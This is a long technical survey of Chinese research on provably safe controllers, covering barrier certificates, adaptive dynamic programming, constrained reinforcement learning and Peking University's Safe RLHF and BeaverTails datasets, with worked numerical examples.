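Several Chinese groups work on proving that a finished controller is safe, mostly with barrier certificates, which are functions that separate a system's reachable states from its unsafe ones. Bai Xue, at the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing, studies how likely a system is to stay safe when chance affects its motion. Xue listed this affiliation on papers from 2022 to September 2026. Naijun Zhan, a frequent co-author, listed both the institute and the Academy's university in 2022. Hengjun Zhao, Xia Zeng and Zhiming Liu, all at Southwest University in Chongqing in 2020, train neural-network controllers and prove them safe. Zhengfeng Yang and Min Zhang, associated with East China Normal University in Shanghai, work on the same problem.

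### Bounding a probability with a certificate

Xue's basic model is a system that moves in steps:

next state = f(x, θ)

Here x is the current state and θ is a random disturbance, drawn anew at each step from the same distribution. The controller is fixed and is part of f, so a policy trained by reinforcement learning fits the model as long as someone can write down how the vehicle responds to it. The task is to show that the system stays in its safe set forever with probability at least ε.

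Xue (2024), in *Sufficient and Necessary Barrier-like Conditions for Safety and Reach-avoid Verification*, does this with a function v that meets four conditions:

- v ≤ 1 − ε at the starting state
- v(x) ≥ the average of v at the next state, for every x in the safe set
- v ≥ 1 at every state outside the safe set
- v ≥ 0 everywhere

Here v may increase after an unlucky disturbance, as long as it does not increase on average, whereas an ordinary barrier certificate may never increase along the system's path.

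Take a drone that tries to follow a straight line. Its distance from the line is x metres, and its corridor ends at 8 metres. Each second, the controller halves the distance with probability 3/4, and a gust doubles it with probability 1/4. The drone starts 1 metre away. A simple candidate is v(x) = x/8, which is never negative and is at least 1 outside the corridor. The average distance one second later is

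¾ · x/2 + ¼ · 2x = 0.875x

This is less than x, so the second condition holds too. At the start v is 1/8, so the drone stays in the corridor forever with probability at least 87.5 per cent.

To see why, imagine 1,000 such drones, and freeze each one at the moment it leaves the corridor. The average of v over all the drones starts at 0.125 and is not expected to rise. Since v is at least 1 for each frozen drone and at least 0 for the others, the average would exceed 0.125 if more than 125 drones left. Apart from chance fluctuations, then, at most 125 can leave, however long they fly. The general form of this argument is an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939, and Prajna and Jadbabaie had already used it for their stochastic certificates.

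The bound of 12.5 per cent is correct but loose. To reach 8 metres, the drone needs three more doublings than halvings, which has a probability of (1/3)³, or about 3.7 per cent, by the standard formula for random walks. The function (x/8)^1.585, whose exponent is the base-2 logarithm of 3, gives exactly this figure as its bound because its average stays constant from one second to the next. The slightly steeper function (x/8)² cannot be used to prove a bound because its average grows by 19 per cent per second, which violates the second condition.

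### What "sufficient and necessary" adds

An engineer who had tried only (x/8)² would have learned nothing about the drone. Most results on barrier certificates for random systems leave engineers in this position because they give only sufficient conditions. Finding a certificate proves safety, but a failed search doesn't show whether the system is not safe enough or the condition is too strict for it. Xue and Ong (2026), in *Converse Barrier Certificates for Set-Based Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification*, give this ambiguity as the practical reason for wanting conditions that are also necessary. C.-H. Luke Ong works at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore.

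For safety over unlimited time, Xue's 2024 theorem rules out the second explanation, because some function meets all four conditions whenever the system stays safe with probability at least ε. Earlier work had shown only that the conditions are sufficient.

To prove the converse, let V(x) be the true probability that the system, starting from x, ever leaves the safe set. V is 1 outside the safe set and never negative. Inside, the chance of leaving from x is the average of the chances from the possible next states, so V equals its own average one step later. V is therefore a certificate. For the drone, V is 1/3 at distances from 4 up to 8 metres, 1/9 from 2 up to 4, 1/27 from 1 up to 2, and so on.

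This helps to interpret a failed search for a certificate, but it doesn't help anyone find one, because an engineer who knew V would already have the answer. If the system is safe enough, a certificate exists, and the search failed because it covered too small a family of functions, such as polynomials up to degree eight. A failed search within one family therefore doesn't prove that the system is unsafe.

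### Reaching a target before anything goes wrong

For many systems, staying safe forever is too much to ask. Gaussian noise that acts at every step will sooner or later push a system out of a bounded safe set, so its probability of staying inside forever is zero. A delivery drone only has to stay inside until it arrives. This is a reach-avoid problem, and the certificate must now bound the probability of success from below, which turns the inequalities round:

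- v ≥ p at the starting state, where p is the probability to be proved
- v(x) ≤ the average of v at the next state, while the system is safe and has not arrived
- v ≤ 1 in the target set
- v ≤ 0 outside the safe set

These four conditions are not enough. A function that equals 1 throughout the safe set and 0 outside it meets them all, and would "prove" that a drone hovering on one spot is certain to succeed, even though that drone never arrives.

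Xue gives two remedies. One is to assume that the system will eventually either reach the target or leave the safe set, in which case the conditions are both sufficient and necessary for bounded functions. The other is to insert a discount factor γ below 1, so that the second condition becomes

v(x) ≤ γ · (average of v at the next state)

At the spot where the drone hovers, this forces v to be zero or less, and the false proof disappears.

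Discounting lowers the probability that a certificate can prove, because late arrivals count for less. Suppose the first drone succeeds once it is within 25 centimetres of its line. Starting from 1 metre, it gets there before leaving the corridor with probability 96.7 per cent. The best certificate proves a probability of at least 93.3 per cent with γ = 0.99 and at least 96.3 per cent with γ = 0.999. Xue shows that the provable probability approaches the true one as γ approaches 1, so the discounted condition is necessary as well as sufficient for any threshold strictly below the true probability.

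Xue and Zhan had earlier studied reach-avoid problems in continuous time with Martin Fränzle of the University of Oldenburg in Germany. In *Reach-Avoid Analysis for Stochastic Differential Equations* (2022), they look for the starting states from which a system succeeds with more than a chosen probability. They object to the amount of computation that grids require, and to the fact that the set engineers usually compute with HJ reachability may include states outside the true set. For a vehicle, that would mean declaring a dangerous starting state safe.

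They instead search for a polynomial. They write each condition as a requirement that some expression be a sum of squares, which can never be negative. A solver for semidefinite programs, a type of convex optimisation problem, then finds the coefficients. If the system's dynamics are polynomial, the resulting set lies inside the true one, apart from the solver's rounding errors.

### Five conditions on three small systems

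By 2025 researchers had proposed several competing conditions for reach-avoid problems. *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared five main ones. Besides Xue and Ong, the team included Peixin Wang of East China Normal University and Đorđe Žikelić of Singapore Management University, who had helped develop two of these conditions.

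The strictest condition uses two functions. One proves that the system stays safe forever with some probability, and the other proves that it moves towards the target by at least a fixed amount per step on average. This works well for computer programs, which stop when they reach their final state, but it fails for a drone in endless Gaussian noise. The two conditions that Žikelić helped to develop need only one function, but they also require a region that the system can never leave, whatever the disturbance. For many systems, the only such region is the whole state space.

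Xue's discounted condition avoids both requirements. Another two-function condition, from earlier work on discrete-time systems, also avoids them and is convex, which lets a semidefinite solver handle it directly. The discounted condition becomes convex once the engineer fixes γ, so Cao and colleagues suggest choosing a value near 1 and raising it if the search fails.

They tried the conditions on three two-variable systems. In the first, the strictest condition failed at every threshold. The discounted one proved success probabilities of 15, 50 and 65 per cent, with polynomials of degree 8, 10 and 16, and the solver's time rose from 2.5 to 18 seconds. In the second system, the strictest condition failed to prove 60 per cent with degree 8 but proved 85 per cent with degree 10. A guarantee of 85 per cent implies one of 60 per cent, so the failure at degree 8 was due to the choice of polynomial.

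Cao and colleagues also tried small neural networks in place of polynomials. These yielded no certificate for the first two systems. For the third, one run with a neural network took 367 seconds, while the solver needed less than a second. The comparison disadvantages neural networks because Cao and colleagues stopped after ten rounds of training and used at most two layers of eight neurons. Neural certificates can also handle systems with non-polynomial dynamics, which the semidefinite method cannot handle directly.

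### From one starting state to a search that must succeed

Cao and colleagues left open whether the discounted condition is necessary for a whole set of starting states. It was known to be necessary only for a single starting state, but engineers usually need a guarantee for a set because sensors are imprecise. Some γ below 1 works for each starting state, but these values might get arbitrarily close to 1 across the set, so that no single γ works for all of them.

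Xue and Ong settled this in August 2026. They assume that the next state depends continuously on the present one, that the safe and target sets are open, that the set of starting states is compact (closed and bounded), and that every starting state has a success probability strictly above the threshold. Then a small shift in the starting state cannot make the discounted chance of success drop suddenly, so a γ that works for one starting state also works for those near it. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the whole set, so the largest of their γ values works for every starting state.

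This theorem's certificate can still jump between neighbouring states, like the drone's staircase, and a polynomial cannot follow a jump closely. *Sufficient and Necessary Continuous Barrier-like Conditions for Discrete-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, September 2026) avoids this problem by using a different condition, taken from earlier work on problems with a time limit. Its theorem also assumes that noise spreads out the next state, so that a very small region has only a very small chance of containing it. A continuous certificate then exists, and so does a polynomial one. For polynomial systems on suitable bounded sets, the semidefinite search is guaranteed to succeed once the certificate's degree is high enough.

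This goes further than the 2024 theorem because a computer can carry out the search. But a search that fails at degree 16 might succeed at degree 18, so the engineer can't tell when to stop.

The assumption about noise also excludes many simple models. It rules out the drone, which has only two possible next positions, and a cart on which random forces disturb only the speed, while its next position follows exactly from its present position and speed. It also rules out the first two systems that Cao and colleagues tested, because noise enters only one of each system's two equations. Polynomial certificates can still exist in such cases, as those experiments show, but the theorem does not guarantee them.

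A companion paper, *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-like Conditions for Continuous-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (Xue, 2026), proves that polynomial certificates also exist in continuous time if the sets have smooth boundaries and noise pushes the system in every direction at every state between the target and the edge of the safe set. The cart with random forces does not meet these conditions either.

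### Training the controller and its certificate together

Xue's theorems apply to a controller that has already been designed. If it has no certificate, the engineer has to design another controller and start again. The Southwest University researchers, working with Taolue Chen of the University of Surrey and Jim Woodcock of both Southwest University and the University of York, combined designing the controller with finding its certificate. In *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (2020), Zhao, Zeng and colleagues train one neural network as the controller and another as its barrier certificate B at the same time. If no certificate fits the current controller, training can change the controller.

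Their running example is a car that drives at constant speed and has to follow a straight line. The state consists of its distance from the line and the error in its direction. The car starts within 1 unit of the line, pointing at most 11 degrees away from it. It must never be more than 5 units away or point more than 90 degrees off course. Random disturbances play no part, so the aim is a proof that the car never reaches an unsafe state. The method is a loop:

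1. Choose sample points from the whole state space. For the car, this is a grid of 256 by 256 points, and no simulated driving is necessary.
2. Train both networks on a loss that penalises three faults: B above zero at a starting state, B at or below zero at an unsafe state, and B failing to fall at a point where it is close to zero. Stop when the loss is zero.
3. Pass the networks to a solver, which searches the continuous state space for any violation, including between the sample points.
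4. If the solver cannot rule out a violation, increase the safety margins in the loss, retrain and check again.

The third step uses a solver to check whether a good result on samples holds for every state in the model. The solver works with whole intervals of values instead of single points, so it can prove that no violation exists. In the car example, the first pair of networks had zero loss on the samples but failed this check. Zhao and colleagues then required B to fall at a rate of at least 0.01 near its zero level, and the retrained pair passed.

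They tested the method on five systems, using a laptop. Training times in the table are averages over five runs.

| System | State variables | Training (seconds) | Verification (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following a line | 2 | 26 | 8 |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 219 | 15 |
| Duffing oscillator | 2 | 219 | 5 |
| Bicycle steering | 3 | 766 | 1,345 |
| Artificial 3D system | 3 | 891 | 6,071 |

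Verification took at most 15 seconds with two variables, but 22 minutes for the bicycle and an hour and 41 minutes for the artificial system. All five cases used small networks of the same size, with five hidden neurons in the controller and ten in the certificate. The extra variable may not account for the whole increase, because the systems' equations also differ, but the trend is discouraging for anything as complicated as a real car.

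Proving that a controller is safe also does little to show that it performs well. The first verified car stayed within the permitted 5 units of its target line but settled far from it. Zhao and colleagues added loss terms that reward settling on the line, and after tuning, the car performed about as well as it did with a classical linear controller.

In 2021 Yang, Zeng, Liu and others developed a scheme that combines reinforcement learning with repeatedly generating certificates. In 2023 Zeng, Yang and others published a training loop that learns from counterexamples. When a check fails, the loop adds the states that violate the conditions to the next round's training data, so the networks learn from their specific errors and not just from wider margins. They ran the check using sums of squares instead of the earlier solver.

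### Controllers with imperfect sensors

The 2020 loop assumes that the controller knows the state exactly. Zhi, Wang and colleagues, including Min Zhang and Ong, drop this assumption in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) by adding a random error to every sensor reading. The controller chooses its action from the noisy reading, while the system evolves from its true state. The controllers are neural networks already trained for their tasks, so the method can check a policy whose designers never considered certificates.

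Their tool, UniQQ, works in up to three stages. It first looks for a certificate proving that no sensor error within the assumed range can lead to an unsafe state. If it finds none in the time allowed, it computes lower and upper bounds on the probability of staying safe forever. The lower bound uses essentially the same four conditions as Xue's safety theorem. The upper bound needs a second certificate, and a smaller gap between the bounds means a more precise result. If the lower bound is too small to be useful, UniQQ instead bounds the probability of staying safe for a limited period.

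If the guarantee covers only a limited period, the certificate's average value may rise slightly at each step. Suppose the certificate starts at 0.01, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and rises by at most 0.001 per step on average. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps is then at most 0.01 + 0.001·T, which is 11 per cent for 100 steps. Zhi and colleagues also derive bounds that change exponentially with time, and in their tests the exponential lower bounds became tighter than the linear ones over longer periods.

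Certificates also become easier to find if the tool checks a condition over k steps together instead of over every single step. The certificate's value can then rise briefly, as long as it has come down again by the end of the k steps. At low noise, the tool could not find an ordinary certificate for two of the four test systems, a pole balanced on a moving cart and an oscillator benchmark called Tora, though simulations of both showed no failures. With k = 2, the tool proved both systems safe.

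The other two systems were a pendulum and a small benchmark called B1. None of the four has more than four state variables. On a 32-core workstation, finding a certificate took from 280 seconds (Tora) to 2,319 seconds (the pole) for the lower bound, and from 895 to 2,892 seconds for the upper bound. Two-step certificates took 25 per cent less time on average but gave looser bounds. Zhi and colleagues also ran simulations to estimate the true probability and trained the certificates to come close to it, which improved the lower bounds by 47.5 per cent on average and the upper bounds by 31.7 per cent. Simulation errors cannot make the bounds false, because the tool still verifies every certificate before using it.

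For comparison, Zhi and colleagues cite an earlier method that builds a finite probabilistic model of the system and can take 50 minutes to check only seven steps. A barrier certificate can cover unlimited time because its conditions apply to single steps, or short blocks of steps, starting from every state.

Wang and Ong had the same affiliation on this paper, but Wang had moved to East China Normal University by December 2025. Both worked with Xue on the comparison of reach-avoid conditions that appeared that month, so these collaborations link groups in Shanghai, Beijing and Singapore.

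### Dimension and the accuracy of the model

The largest system in any of these experiments has four variables, whereas the Tsinghua group's largest simulated robot task has 112 sensor readings. A neural network can represent a certificate with many inputs, but checking it is much harder than training it. UniQQ checks the condition on averages at the points of a grid and adds a margin that covers the states in between. The margin depends on how quickly the dynamics, the controller and the certificate can change between states. Halving the distance between grid points halves the margin but multiplies the number of points by 4 for a system with two variables and by 64 for one with six, so grid size limits verification just as it limits HJ reachability.

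Polynomial certificates need no grid, but they also grow as variables are added. A polynomial of degree 16 has 153 coefficients in two variables and 74,613 in six. Xue and colleagues argue that solvers handle semidefinite programs in polynomial time. This is true for a program of a given size, but the program grows with every added variable and every increase in degree.

Zhao and colleagues expect better sampling and other verification tools to improve the scaling. Zhi and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend heavily on how well the certificates are trained, and they plan to use more advanced deep learning methods. Better training may produce tighter certificates, but it does not reduce the number of grid points the tool has to check.

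All the methods also need equations for the system's dynamics. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a third neural network could learn the dynamics from data. The proof would then apply to the learned network, so someone would still have to bound the difference between that network and the real vehicle. The other papers allow for some uncertainty by including random disturbances or sensor errors, but they have to assume the distributions.

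In the drone example, the certificate x/8 remains valid even if gusts double the distance with probability 1/3 instead of the assumed 1/4. The true chance of leaving the corridor then rises from 3.7 to 12.5 per cent, which is exactly the bound that x/8 proves. The tighter certificate, (x/8)^1.585, becomes invalid as soon as gusts are even slightly more frequent than assumed. A loose bound can therefore be worth keeping as protection against errors in the model. If gusts double the distance with probability 1/2, both certificates fail and the drone is certain to leave the corridor eventually, and an engineer can find out whether gusts are that frequent only by measuring the wind.

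## Adaptive dynamic programming and the automation journals

More than a decade before the Tsinghua group combined reachability with deep learning, researchers in Chinese automation departments were training small neural networks to act as near-optimal controllers, a method they call adaptive dynamic programming (ADP). ADP is meant to run a generator, a chemical plant or a vehicle at the lowest total cost. Limits on the state entered the field late. *An Overview of Research on Adaptive Dynamic Programming* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) lists five directions for future work, including time delays and learning during operation, but not safety. *Research Advances on Data-driven Adaptive Critic Control* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists safe learning as one of eight families of methods.

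The Chinese work developed around two centres. Huaguang Zhang, first author on the 2013 survey, was then at Northeastern University in Shenyang, which has a state key laboratory for automating process industries. Derong Liu was a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing from 2008 to 2016. Southern University of Science and Technology's faculty page, *LIU Derong*, lists a later post at Guangdong University of Technology, a chair in Shenzhen since July 2022, and a tenured professorship at the University of Illinois Chicago since 2006. Qinglai Wei wrote with Zhang from 2008, wrote with both Zhang and Liu in 2010, and published a book on ADP with Liu and others in 2017.

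Ding Wang's career also connects the two centres. According to the author's note in Wang's *Research Progress on Learning-based Robust Adaptive Critic Control*, Wang earned a master's degree at Northeastern in 2009 and a doctorate at the Institute of Automation in 2012, then became a professor at Beijing University of Technology. Wang and Liu are co-authors on the 2025 review.

### The value-function equation and the critic

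ADP builds on dynamic programming, which the American mathematician Richard Bellman set out in 1957. Bellman observed that after the first step of an optimal plan, the remaining steps must be optimal from wherever the first one leads. If J*(s) is the lowest total cost from state s, then

J*(s) = min over actions of { l(s, a) + γ·J*(s′) }

where l is the cost of running the system for one step and s′ is the next state. The HJ reachability equation has a similar form, but it keeps only the worst moment, while here the costs add up. J* therefore measures how expensive the future will be, not how dangerous.

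Solving this equation exactly requires working backwards through every state, and the computation needed grows very rapidly with the number of variables. Paul Werbos, an American researcher, proposed approximating J* with a trainable function, called the critic, and improving it while moving forwards in time. In the basic design, a second network chooses the action and a third predicts the next state. Some later designs need only the critic, because a formula gives the best action once J* is known. Reinforcement learning uses the same idea, and Zhang and colleagues list the term as one of several names for ADP.

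Take the cart again, this time with a motor of unlimited force and the task of coming to rest at position 0. Let the running cost be x² + v² + u², where u is the acceleration. In continuous time, Bellman's equation becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) equation,

0 = min over u of { x² + v² + u² + rate of change of J* }

In other words, the remaining cost falls exactly as fast as the cart incurs new cost. A suitable critic is w₁x² + w₂xv + w₃v², with three weights to learn. Suppose all three start at 1. For a cart at rest at position 1, the best action is then u = −0.5, and the expression in brackets comes to 0.75 instead of 0. Training shrinks such errors at many states by adjusting the weights until they reach √3, 2 and √3. The resulting controller is u = −x − √3·v.

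An error of zero does not guarantee a good controller. The weights −√3, 2 and −√3 solve the same equation, but their controller, u = −x + √3·v, drives the cart away from its target faster and faster. This is one reason ADP papers give so much space to proving stability, which means that the state settles at its target. Zhang and colleagues credit Murray and others with the first such proof for an iterative algorithm, in 2002. That algorithm has to start from a controller that already stabilises the system. For systems that move in discrete time steps, later algorithms can start from a critic that is zero everywhere.

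### Keeping the state within limits

A stable controller can still exceed a limit on the way to its target. If the cart starts at position 4.5 with speed 4, the learned controller brakes hard, but the cart reaches about 5.4 before it turns back. Stronger braking would keep it below 5.

One remedy is to change the variables so that the limit lies infinitely far away. *Safety aware model-based reinforcement learning for optimal control* (2021) gives a formula for this, which for limits of −5 and 5 becomes

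z = ln( (5 + x) / (5 − x) )

z is 0 at the centre, 1.4 at position 3, 4.6 at position 4.9 and 6.9 at position 4.99. The engineer transforms the speed in the same way, rewrites the equations of motion in the new variables, penalises z² instead of x², and trains the critic as before. At position 4.9, a given speed changes z about 25 times as fast as it does at the centre, so the penalty strongly favours braking near the limit.

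No finite z corresponds to a position of 5 or more, so proving that z stays bounded also proves that the cart stays within its limits. This turns a safety problem into the kind of stability problem ADP researchers are used to solving. A low total cost is not enough to prove safety, because the logarithm rises so slowly that a path can touch the limit for an instant and still have a finite cost.

The change of variables doesn't give the cart any more braking power. With unlimited force, every state inside the limits is feasible, so there is no need to compute a feasible set. With the original motor limit of 0.5, no allowed force can keep the cart inside the limits from some of those states, such as (3, 2). The feasible set then has to be computed, which is the problem the Tsinghua group works on.

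Other ADP researchers keep the original variables and add to the running cost a barrier term that rises steeply near the limit. *Safe Q-Learning for Data-Driven Nonlinear Optimal Control* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this for systems whose equations are unknown, but its method starts from a working controller designed in advance. *Data-Model Hybrid-Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Avoidance Control* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2025) uses a barrier term to steer around several moving unsafe zones.

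Shangguan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *HJB-based online safety-embedded critic learning for uncertain systems with self-triggered mechanism*, object that barrier terms make safety depend on what the critic learns, and on smoothness assumptions that some systems violate. Most of the team is at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, with one co-author at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They impose a CBF condition instead, through a Lagrange multiplier that a formula supplies at every state:

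λ = max{ 0, −m/r }

Here m is the margin by which the unconstrained controller meets the CBF condition, and r measures how strongly the input affects the CBF. When m is positive, λ is zero and the constraint doesn't change the controller. When m is negative, λ is just large enough for the controller to meet the condition.

The Tsinghua algorithm needs a neural network to learn its multiplier, whereas Shangguan and colleagues can calculate theirs with a formula because they know the equations of motion except for some constants. They estimate these constants while the system runs and keep it inside a smaller safe set, which expands to the full one as the estimates improve. The formula works only with a suitable CBF. For the cart, the motor affects position only through speed, so choosing b = 5 − x makes r zero and the formula divides by zero.

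Researchers outside China also use this approach. In *Safe Adaptive Feedback Control via Barrier States* (2026), Satharasi, Ogri and colleagues at the University of Florida treat the barrier's value as an additional state variable that the critic penalises, and test the method on simulated obstacle avoidance.

### Two recent results

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) follow the typical form of this literature in *Knowledge-driven Efficient Safe Critic Learning Control for Nonlinear Systems*, published in the August issue of Acta Automatica Sinica, a leading Chinese automation journal. They study discrete-time nonlinear systems with state constraints and use a barrier function to turn the constrained problem into an unconstrained one. To speed up learning, they reuse knowledge from earlier tasks, with a weight that fades so that those tasks do not distort the final controller. They prove that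 the algorithm converges, give a criterion for stability, and present two numerical simulations.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Safety Mechanism for Industrial Process Control* is closer to a real plant, although its method is called safe RL, not ADP. The system is a simulated distillation column that purifies ethylene glycol, with five cooperating controllers for steam, reflux, two outflows and a cooling temperature. The constraints apply to the liquid level at the bottom of the column and to product purity. A safety mechanism corrects risky actions before they take effect, and the controllers learn from both the original and the corrected action.

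After 40 days of training, output was 5.72 per cent higher and average net profit 49.26 per cent higher than under manual operation, and the product always met its purity requirement. The comparison does not show how much of this gain a conventional automatic controller would have achieved. As in this example, safety in this field usually means keeping a few measured quantities within a range that the plant's engineers already know.

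### Stability, state limits and expected cost

Control engineers distinguish this kind of safety from stability and from fault tolerance, the ability to keep working acceptably when a part such as a motor fails. The cart that overshoots to 5.4 is stable but breaks its limit. A cart parked at 4.9 respects the limit but never reaches its target. If a fault halves the braking force, the feasible set shrinks, so a fault-tolerant controller may let the cart cross the limit before bringing it back to its target.

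Machine-learning researchers start from the CMDP instead. Acta Automatica Sinica published a survey of their work by three researchers at China University of Mining and Technology in Xuzhou. Wang, Wang and Cheng (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish three forms of constraint:

- a hard constraint limits the cost at every step
- a soft constraint limits the expected total cost
- a chance constraint gives the first unsafe step a cost of 1, ends the run there, and limits the expected cost

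They say that hard constraints usually require information from a model, while soft constraints are more common in model-free methods. They interpret the chance constraint as a limit on the probability of an unsafe step, but discounting makes it looser. The expected cost equals the Tsinghua group's feasibility function, which gives little weight to distant failures. With γ = 0.99, a policy that is certain to crash after 300 steps satisfies a limit of 0.05.

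Wang, Wang and Cheng also compare methods by when they are safe. They describe methods with a Lagrange multiplier as unsafe during training but safe afterwards. Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recorded data, does no harm in training because it never acts, but most versions guarantee nothing once the policy is in use. Barrier functions can protect the system in both phases, but designers have to choose the functions and weights carefully. Wang, Wang and Cheng note that these methods do not address whether the system settles at its target. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constraints*, take a stricter view, closer to that of control engineers. They equate safety with satisfying the constraints at every time step of training.

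One method in the 2023 survey came from alignment researchers. Saunders and others had people watch an agent play Atari games and block its dangerous actions, then trained a second model to imitate the blocking. Wang, Wang and Cheng conclude that this prevents only fairly simple accidents, and that a complex environment could require more than a year of human supervision. They present it alongside barrier functions and safety filters as one more way to keep an agent away from danger. The applications they review are driving, robots, industrial processes, power grids and healthcare.

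Other Chinese-language surveys also concentrate on physical systems. *Safe reinforcement learning and its applications in robotics* is by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) at the National University of Defense Technology. *强化学习与自适应动态规划* ("Reinforcement learning and adaptive dynamic programming"), by Wen, Yang and colleagues (2023) at institutions including Northeastern University, connects the two traditions for groups of machines that have to coordinate.

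### Where the groups publish

ADP, verification and the Tsinghua group's work share much of their mathematics, but the papers mostly appear in different venues. The ADP sample is the 17 consecutive references on safe or constrained control in the 2025 review. The verification sample is four papers: Southwest University's paper on jointly training a controller and its certificate, the 2021 paper on alternating reinforcement learning with certificate generation, the UniQQ tool paper, and the reach-avoid analysis by Xue, Zhan and Fränzle. The Tsinghua sample is the group's papers on reachability-constrained learning, reach-avoid policy iteration and the safety paradox.

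| Sample | Control journals | Neural-network and cybernetics journals | Verification conferences | Machine-learning conferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP (17 papers) | 9 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Verification groups (4 papers) | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Tsinghua (3 papers) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The verification and Tsinghua samples are small and leave out preprints, so they cannot establish the shares for each group's whole output. The ADP sample covers work that Chinese ADP researchers cite, including papers by authors in the United States and Europe. The ADP pattern is still clear, because only one of the first 185 references in the review by Wang, Zhao and colleagues is a conference paper, which Werbos presented at a control conference in 1989.

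The papers suggest that expectations differ by venue. A typical ADP journal paper proves convergence and stability, then illustrates the result on one or two simulated systems. Papers at a verification conference such as Computer Aided Verification, where UniQQ appeared, need a proof that software can check, and they report how long the check takes on benchmark systems. Papers at the machine-learning conferences ICML and ICLR compare a new algorithm with several others over many tasks and repeated training runs. The Tsinghua papers also contain theorems, but most of their experimental sections are comparisons of this kind.

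The way Chinese universities evaluate their staff may encourage the preference for journals, though the evidence is indirect. Beijing University of Technology's online repository lists the indexes that cover each paper. For the safe Q-learning paper by Zhao and colleagues, these include the Science Citation Index Expanded, which covers only journals. The website of Acta Automatica Sinica lists the indexes that cover the journal. Liu's page at Southern University of Science and Technology mentions a place on Clarivate's list of highly cited researchers, which is based on journal papers. These examples show which signs of prestige the institutions display, but promotion rules or researchers' own accounts would be better evidence of how researchers choose where to submit their work.

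Chinese evaluation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the habit is older and international. The University of Illinois Chicago page *Derong Liu* lists 34 selected publications: six books, 28 journal papers and no conference papers. Seventeen of the journal papers had appeared by August 2008, when Liu joined the Institute of Automation. Liu also edited a leading neural-network journal from 2010 to 2015, and three of the 17 papers in the ADP sample appeared there later.

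The division affects which ideas reach ADP researchers, because alignment researchers publish mainly at machine-learning conferences and as preprints. The references in the 2025 ADP review lead to almost none of that work. Readers of the same journal can find some of it in the survey by Wang, Wang and Cheng, which covers Constrained Policy Optimization, OpenAI's Safety Gym and the human-blocking experiment.

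## Peking University: from safe robots to language models

Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence started from constrained reinforcement learning, a literature that ADP researchers rarely cite. The group first built software for training simulated robots under a CMDP. In 2023 it used the same mathematics to train a language model, calling the method Safe RLHF. Safe RLHF is the strongest known link between Chinese safe learning and alignment research, but the group had to weaken the safety constraint to make the method work.

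Yang trained as a machine-learning researcher, largely in Britain. Peking University's faculty page, *Yaodong Yang*, lists a first degree from the University of Science and Technology of China, a master's from Imperial College London and a doctorate from University College London. It lists reinforcement learning, game theory and multi-agent systems as research areas. The Berggruen Institute's fellowship page, also titled *Yaodong Yang*, adds earlier jobs at the insurer American International Group, Huawei UK and King's College London. Yang is also chief scientist for language-model safety at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and led alignment work on Baichuan2 and other Chinese language models.

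### American tools for constrained robots

The group's robot work builds on two American projects. Achiam, Held and colleagues developed Constrained Policy Optimization at Berkeley in 2017. At each update, their algorithm looks for the policy with the highest reward that stays close to the current one and keeps estimated cost within the limit. In 2019 Achiam, by then at OpenAI, released Safety Gym with Alex Ray and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. Safety Gym scores reward and cost separately, so every task is a CMDP. The accompanying code included PPO with a Lagrange multiplier, which Safe RLHF later used.

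In 2022 members of the Peking group contributed an algorithm, Constrained Update Projection, which first changes the policy to earn more reward and then moves it back towards the policies that meet the constraint. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou et al., 2023) presented a software library for the whole field. OpenAI had stopped maintaining its code, which ran on outdated software. OmniSafe lists 33 algorithms, including Constrained Policy Optimization, the OpenAI methods and the group's own. None of them uses HJ reachability or a CBF, so the group adopted safe RL as machine-learning researchers practised it, without the methods control engineers had added. The group also built Safety-Gymnasium, where some tasks require simulated animals and humanoids to run without exceeding a speed limit.

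In the abstract, Ji and colleagues describe the philosophy of safe RL as "to align RL agents with harmless intentions and safe behavioral patterns". This is the vocabulary of alignment research, but the algorithms have no access to intentions and only reduce a cost that a simulator calculates, for instance from a robot's position. Still, the wording shows that the group saw safe RL and alignment as related before its paper on Safe RLHF appeared.

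Many of the same people did both kinds of work. Six of the eight people who wrote Safe RLHF also co-wrote OmniSafe. They include Safe RLHF's first author, who is listed as Josef Dai on one paper and Juntao Dai on the other, with the same email address.

### Separate labels for helpfulness and harm

In ordinary RLHF, annotators make a single judgement on each pair of responses, so they have to decide for themselves how to weigh harm against helpfulness. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A detailed, well-organised answer is more helpful than a refusal, but also more harmful. Safe RLHF therefore collects separate judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness for each pair.

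The group had developed this procedure for a dataset described in *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Annotators first check a question and its answer against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, violence, privacy violation, self-harm, and "controversial topics, politics". The pair counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any category. Annotators judge the question and answer together because a good answer can make a dangerous question harmless. They then rank several answers to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In the harmlessness ranking, every safe answer must come above every unsafe one.

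The larger version of BeaverTails has 333,963 annotations of question-answer pairs and 361,903 comparisons for each of the two rankings. This dataset also draws on Western work. Most of the questions come from a collection that Anthropic published, in which people tried to provoke harmful answers. The answers come from Alpaca-7B, a model that Stanford researchers made from Meta's LLaMA.

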